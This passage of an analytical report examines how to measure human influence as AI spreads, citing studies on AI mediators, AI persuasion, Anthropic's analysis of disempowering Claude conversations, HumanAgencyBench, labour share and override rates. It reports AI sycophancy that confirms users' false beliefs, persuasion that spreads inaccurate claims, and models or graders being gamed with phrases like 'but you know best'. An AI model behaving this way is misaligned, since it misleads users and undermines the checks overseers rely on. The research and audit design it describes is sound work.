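Researchers can check this later stage in American rulemaking because agencies publish both the proposed and the final text of a rule. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments to individual requirements in rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five comments addressed, compared with 52% of the rest. This gap doesn't by itself show that comments influenced the agency, because some rules attract both more comments and more revisions.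 Among requirements within the same rule, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The agency made most of its revisions to requirements that no comment in the sample had addressed.

Fan and Yao also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they didn't change the rule in response. An agency that used AI to acknowledge every argument could look much more attentive without being more responsive. To connect the two stages, researchers could randomly give officials a briefing with or without the objection and compare the policies they recommend. Officials might take more care in an exercise than in routine consultations, but the difference would show whether the objection could change their recommendations.

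### AI as a mediator

AI can also help a group write a joint statement. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings to simulate an election and select a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it.

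Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Analysis of the wording suggested that the revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than their numbers would imply. The groups had no power to make policy, so the experiment could not show whether this gave the minority any influence over decisions.

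Other designs could lower it. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulate a process in which an AI proposes compromise texts and groups merge around them. The AI weights each group by its size, and the process stops as soon as a majority has formed, so it need not offer the remaining people anything. How much influence a smaller group has also depends heavily on the exact formula. Suppose eight people want a tax of 0 and two want a tax of 10. A weighted average would set the tax at 2. Briman and colleagues describe their compromise as an average of this kind, but the formula they give minimises the weighted total distance to the two groups' positions, which would set the tax at 0 and leave the two dissenters with no effect on the result.

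The MIT thesis *Beyond Majority* describes a system that rewrites policy propositions to increase agreement and narrow differences between groups, while trying to preserve the original intent. It uses language models and survey data to simulate how different groups would respond. The chosen rewrite raised simulated agreement, but the simulation matched real opinions poorly even before the rewriting. In a separate survey of real people, 58.1% agreed with a proposition from the project. Nobody was asked about the original version at the same time, so the survey cannot show whether the rewriting helped. It also does not show whether minorities gained or lost influence.

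Simulated groups are a particular risk for minorities. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which tests the use of AI personas to raise missing perspectives in a discussion, notes earlier findings that language models portray minority views less accurately and can caricature them. Vaguer wording can also increase agreement. For example, 45% of residents might support a congestion charge while 75% support "fair measures to reduce traffic", but opponents of the charge gain nothing from the vaguer wording if the council introduces the charge anyway. Researchers could ask dissenters which policies they think the new wording rules out, then check whether the council agrees.

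### AI that changes what people want

AI can also influence citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with AI moved people's agreement with a political statement by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. For conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the average effect faded at the same rate, between 3 and 4 points would remain after a month.

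Effects on choices between candidates vary more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Participants in these trials agreed to talk to an AI about politics, which many people would not ordinarily do. The models are at least a year old, so newer ones may be more persuasive.

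People can encounter AI's views without seeking a political conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries placed above or among search results moved people's attitudes and policy support towards the summary's position, compared with results without a summary.

Writing assistants may affect both what people think and what they tell the government. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) describes two experiments in which about 2,600 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side by up to roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Warning people about the bias did not prevent this. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they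 are weak evidence of how long the change lasts.

AI may also remove the most personal parts of a consultation response. *DOCKET* (2026) compares real comments on 558 American regulatory dockets with comments that a small OpenAI model generated. Arguments from values such as fairness made up 26.6% of the points in the human comments but 4.5% of those in the AI comments, where personal experience made up 0.8%. A person who gave the model her own notes would probably get a better comment, but someone who asked it to write the whole response might submit a view she had never held.

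A match between policy and public preference does not show human influence if AI helped to form that preference, as in the earlier example of a ministry that used an AI assistant to build support for the ministry's bill. The deletion test has the same weakness. Deleting 200 responses might clearly change a summary, but if an AI assistant had suggested the objection to all 200 people, some of that influence would belong to whoever designed the assistant.

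Removing the AI may not reveal its effect either. Gauthier and colleagues' *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment with about 5,000 American users of X. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had already led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following. A researcher who tested only the switch to the chronological feed could have concluded that the algorithm did not matter.

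### Informing and steering

Newspapers, parties, churches and advertisers have long shaped what people want. If a preference counted only when nobody had influenced it, no democracy would have followed its citizens' preferences. AI influence on preferences is therefore not always a loss of human influence. A voter who changes her mind after an AI correctly explains a tax proposal may be better able to say what she wants.

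The reply is weaker when an AI's influence is hard to see or contest. A party's leaflet is public, so its opponents can answer it, but they cannot answer private conversations with an AI assistant. One company's model can also talk to millions of people, but some newspapers and broadcasters have had similar reach, so this difference is partly a matter of degree.

Evidence can help distinguish informing people from steering them. Suppose a housing reform would benefit half the people it affects and cost the other half money, and at first nobody knows which half they are in.

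| Support for the reform | People who would gain | People who would lose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After an AI that informs | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| After an AI that steers | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first AI helped people work out where their interests lay, yet a poll would show that it had no effect. The second moved everyone in the same direction whatever their interests, and the poll would show a ten-point rise. This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may support a reform that costs them money if they think it is fair, and good information about a dangerous product should turn almost everybody against it.

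Researchers could therefore randomly assign people to an AI instructed to argue for the reform, argue against it or explain it neutrally, or to a balanced briefing that supporters and opponents had both approved. If support rose to 60% when the AI argued for the reform and fell to 40% when it argued against it, whoever wrote the instructions would largely determine what people wanted. If the neutral AI and the balanced briefing produced similar opinions, that would suggest the neutral AI informed people.

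Researchers would also need to test what people had learned. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but that methods that made it more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. People could therefore leave a conversation with more reasons for their opinion and more false beliefs. Researchers could correct the false claims, supply important facts the AI had omitted, and ask for people's opinions again a month later. If most people returned to their earlier view, the AI had probably steered them. If most kept the new view, that would be weaker evidence that the AI had informed them, because people often keep an opinion after learning that the reasons for it were wrong.

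## Usage logs, economic series and plans for regular tracking

Persuasion experiments cover only people who agreed to take part. AI companies have a much larger record in their logs of daily chatbot conversations, and statistical agencies publish economic figures every quarter. These sources suit regular tracking because they grow without anyone commissioning a new study, although neither was designed to measure human influence.

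### Chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two researchers who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper supervised the work. The study treats a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the site is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

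Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor who could disempower a patient, even if he never does, because he controls her access to medicines and shapes how she understands her illness.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed the less relevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a minor statistic counts as a mild risk to beliefs, while confirming a delusion counts as severe. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the study.

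| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are the least certain. In a validation test, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating everything "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. Severe cases are also so rare that a small error rate could distort the results. If the AI wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as a severe risk to beliefs, half the apparent cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

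The risk was highest for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. In Anthropic's summary, the rate was about 3% for legal and government topics and about 1.2% for business and finance. The legal and government category presumably includes both tenants asking about a lease and officials drafting a rule, so its rate does not show how much officials defer to Claude.

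Users usually invited the behaviour. Claude most often risked distorting their beliefs by agreeing with what they already suspected, for example that ordinary coincidences proved someone was watching them. It most often risked distorting their actions by writing complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later told Claude they regretted it. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

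Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. An agency that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore overlook people the chatbot had misled.

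Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain, and emotional conversations would then make up more of the sample.

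### Testing the assistant

Researchers can also test assistants directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future. One AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

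| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
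| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |

Claude models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Newer models did not reliably score higher. A Claude 3.5 model scored 94% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not apply to current assistants.

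The marking is partly a matter of opinion. The 468 people who marked a sample of the replies often disagreed with one another, and the AI marker's scores agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people's scores did. Some users would also dislike a high-scoring assistant. For example, someone who has already thought hard about a job offer may just want a recommendation.

### From conversations to institutions

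Neither study measures influence over institutions. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write her whole benefit appeal, sends it unchanged and wins. Sharma and colleagues' classifier might flag the conversation because she delegated so much, even though she changed what an institution did. If the benefit office automated its refusals, logs from a consumer chatbot would not record this, because the office's software would run elsewhere.

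Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured, but they suggest a way the two could be connected. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if AI distorts the values expressed in that joint work, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

A company that studies its own logs decides which questions to ask. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company could review the groups' results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what they published. The company has also released the combined data from each project.

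A Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations with Claude that it studied. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. A group at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save.

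The programme lets outsiders choose the questions, but Claude still answers them. If a researcher asks what kind of advice people seek, for example, Claude answers for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their sizes. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and the researcher cannot open the conversations to check.

The same method could reveal more inside a public agency, which holds both its officials' conversations with AI and the decisions that followed. Outside researchers could count how often officials asked AI for a recommendation and then issued it unchanged. They would still need trials or provisional decisions to find out what the officials would have done without AI.

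### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole systems. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much content people still make, and for the state, AI's role in law and policy.

AI's share of GDP is hard to define because national accounts divide income among workers, owners and government, not between people and machines. Suppose a law firm earns £1 million, pays £50,000 for AI, and has AI do work that would have cost £600,000 in lawyers' time. AI's share of the firm's revenue is 5% if measured by what the firm pays for AI, and 60% if measured by what the same work would have cost in lawyers' time. Figures on AI investment, or on how many firms use AI, do not help in choosing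 between these measures.

Company minutes seldom record how much an AI contributed to a decision. The trial in which analysts followed an AI agent's leaning shows that the contribution can be large, but not how large it is in companies generally. A survey could take a random sample of decisions above a certain value and ask the people responsible to reconstruct what the AI did. Their answers would be more reliable if they had written down their preferred option beforehand.

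Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure because payments leave records. Visa and Mastercard announced systems in 2025 for payments by AI agents, which could make such purchases easier to identify. But software was bidding for online advertising and trading shares without anyone approving each transaction before language models existed, so a total that included these transactions would already have been large. The trend in how much software is allowed to spend without approval would be more informative.

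There is more data on content. Liang and colleagues also estimate that, by late 2024, AI helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that AI wrote about half of new web articles, but that people wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results. This gap matters because an article that nobody reads has little effect on culture. Detection tools cannot show whether an AI supplied the argument or only polished the sentences.

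For the state, public registers list some government uses of AI, and the complexity of legislation is an indirect measure. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of parliamentary language suggesting that British MPs use chatbots to write speeches. An MP loses little influence if an AI writes the speech she would have given anyway and a great deal if it chooses her position, but both speeches could contain the same telltale phrases.

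### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is an appealing indicator because statisticians have measured it for decades and because, in the gradual disempowerment argument, people's influence depends partly on their wages and on being needed as workers. American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

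Other published figures are higher because they measure something different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation, and put it at 53.8% for nonfarm businesses in the last quarter of 2025. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that this share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. Fortune (2026) gives 52.8% for the second quarter.

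Most of this decline came before chatbots. After 2010 the share was already mostly between 54% and 57%, so at least nine of the thirteen points had been lost by then. GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Economists disagree about AI's role in the recent decline. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. But S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor since the pandemic, because companies spend heavily on computing and the returns go mainly to shareholders.

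Labour's share of national income can also fall when workers have lost nothing. ITIF, a Washington think tank, points out that national income includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68% and rental income by 92%. If workers receive 50 out of a national income of 100 and rental income then rises by 5, labour's share falls from 50% to 47.6%, although no worker's pay has changed.

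Even a perfectly measured labour share would be a weak sign of influence. Two ports could each spend half their income on wages, yet a strike might stop every ship at one while automatic cranes kept 80% of the cargo moving at the other. The dockers at the second port would have much less bargaining power, but the labour share would be the same until the owner took advantage of this. If the government then taxed the port's profits and paid every citizen an income, people would keep their power as consumers, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their labour. To measure the influence that comes from being needed, researchers would have to estimate how much output would continue if people stopped working.

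### Adoption and control

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects such indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. Having these scattered figures in one place is useful, but more AI influence does not necessarily mean less human influence. The Colorado social workers, for example, used risk scores and still had a large impact of their own.

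The main objection to measures of AI adoption is therefore that people may gain control even as they hand work to AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code. They are not necessarily disempowered, and many would say the AI does valuable work for them. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the loss of agency at RAND, says his own agency has grown in many ways because he can now build apps and simulations. The Stanford finding that people usually set the direction also supports the objection.

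The objection is strongest when one person has a clear aim. The post on measuring disempowerment compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from what it offers. The second person may like the picture without having decided much about it. Researchers could test for this by asking people, such as a minister preparing a bill, to write down what they want before they use an AI, and then having others judge how well the result matches.

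Individual control also doesn't guarantee collective control. Even if every official in a ministry directs their AI carefully, the ministry could consider fewer policies than before if all the AIs run on the same model and suggest similar options. Low adoption doesn't guarantee human influence either. A ministry that used AI only to choose which five proposals reached the minister would score close to zero on most measures of adoption, but AI would still limit the minister's choices.

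The post recommends pairing adoption data with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI, tests of how well they can predict what it will do, and planted errors that reviewers should catch. Interviews are a good way to learn why people defer to AI, but they cannot establish whether someone has control, because people often misjudge their own influence.

Another test is to change what people ask for and measure how many decisions change as a result. Suppose two benefit offices each have AI draft 90% of their decisions, and managers in both decide that a claimant's first missed appointment should no longer reduce her payment. In one office, 95% of the affected decisions change, but in the other only 40% do, because staff keep accepting drafts that reflect the old rule. The offices have the same adoption rate, but managers have far more control over decisions in the first. These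 figures don't measure claimants' influence, which would depend on whether anyone outside the offices could have got the rule changed.

### Audits, thresholds and trends

Developers and governments already assess whether a new AI model could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks. RAND's planned agency audits would add an assessment of a model's likely effect on human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux want benchmarks that detect when an AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes which options reach human decision-makers. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of these coalitions as a dimension of AI risk.

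Auditors would need to examine how each institution uses a model as well as the model itself, because the same model can affect decisions differently depending on whether officials see its advice by default or have to click for it.

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation, which would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. Voters might insist that people draw electoral boundaries even if an AI could do it more accurately. For a power grid, having enough staff who can still run it by hand may matter more.

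Boudreaux's warning signs are overrides, time to decide and the scope of the AI's authority. He stresses the trend in each, because each decision to delegate can be reasonable while thousands of them together leave nobody really deciding. The scope of authority is the simplest to record, since an institution has to set the AI's permissions anyway. Override rates are ambiguous, and so are decision times, since an official may work faster simply because an AI has found the right page. The table shows two offices that started from the same position.

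| What the office records | At the start | Office A, a year later | Office B, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Typical time per case | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Largest payment AI can approve alone | £100 | £500 | £500 |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 80% | 30% |

All three of Boudreaux's trends are the same in both offices. Only the planted errors suggest that the AI in Office A has improved while the reviewers in Office B have stopped checking.

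Trends can also mislead when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 chatbot conversations concern relationships, 8% of those are potentially disempowering, and the other 9,000 are harmless coding requests. The overall rate is 0.8%. If coding requests grow to 19,000, the rate halves to 0.4%, although there are still 80 potentially disempowering conversations. Publishing rates by topic would avoid this.

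The AI model that rates conversations will also change. If a newer model rates them more strictly, disempowerment will appear to rise. Sharma and colleagues used one set of classifiers for their whole historical sample, which avoids the problem for a single study. In a series that runs for decades, each new classifier would need to rate a sample that the old one had already rated.

### One index or several measures

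A single index would attract more attention than a dozen separate series. Newspapers could report it, legislators could ask ministers why it had fallen, and an agency would find it harder to publicise only its best results.

In a combined score, gains in one component can hide losses in another. Suppose an agency scores 70 out of 100 on each of contestability, comprehensibility and counterfactual impact. It then introduces an AI that explains every decision clearly and follows managers' instructions closely, but the agency also abolishes most appeals. Its scores become 20 for contestability and 95 for each of the others. The average is still 70. A geometric mean would fall to about 57, which would indicate a problem, but readers would still not know that the agency had abolished most appeals.

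Averaging the components also requires a common unit, so that ten points of comprehensibility can make up for ten points of contestability. That may suit a manager comparing offices, but it is unlikely to suit a claimant who understands why she was wrongly refused and can do nothing about it. Separate measures, with an automatic review when any of them falls sharply, would keep most of the benefit of a headline figure. Each should also be measured separately for officials, claimants and citizens, because their influence can move in opposite directions.

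### What happens when measures become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Override rates are especially vulnerable because managers can order staff to override more often.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers override 40, and 30 of those overrides are correct. That leaves 20 wrong recommendations in place and adds 10 new errors, for a total of 30. The agency then sets a target of 100 overrides, and reviewers choose the additional 60 at random. These correct only about one more error and introduce about 59, so the total rises to roughly 88. The agency can report that its override rate rose from 4% to 10%, even though its errors almost tripled.

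Other measures can be gamed in similar ways. Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving files open, and an agency can meet a participation threshold by hiring people to sign whatever the AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rules requiring human oversight give organisations an incentive to evade them, since those that do can work faster and more cheaply than those that comply.

AI developers could game tests of their models too. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not use HumanAgencyBench scores as optimisation targets. A model that asked a clarifying question before every answer might score better while mostly wasting people's time. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in the AI grader they used to judge replies. It sometimes rated identical advice differently if the assistant added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained a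 model to score well with that grader might teach it to add the phrase without making users more independent.

Agencies can make gaming harder by having outside auditors choose the planted errors and the cases to review, and by changing them regularly. Keeping the details secret helps but makes the results harder for the public to check, so auditors could publish each set of test cases after retiring it.

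It also helps to choose measures that are hard to improve without helping people. An agency can raise its override rate without benefiting anyone. Auditors could instead measure how quickly the agency corrects wrongful refusals, using a random sample that includes people who never appealed. The easiest way to improve the score may then be to correct wrongful refusals faster. The agency might still neglect whatever the auditors do not measure, such as people who gave up before they finished applying.
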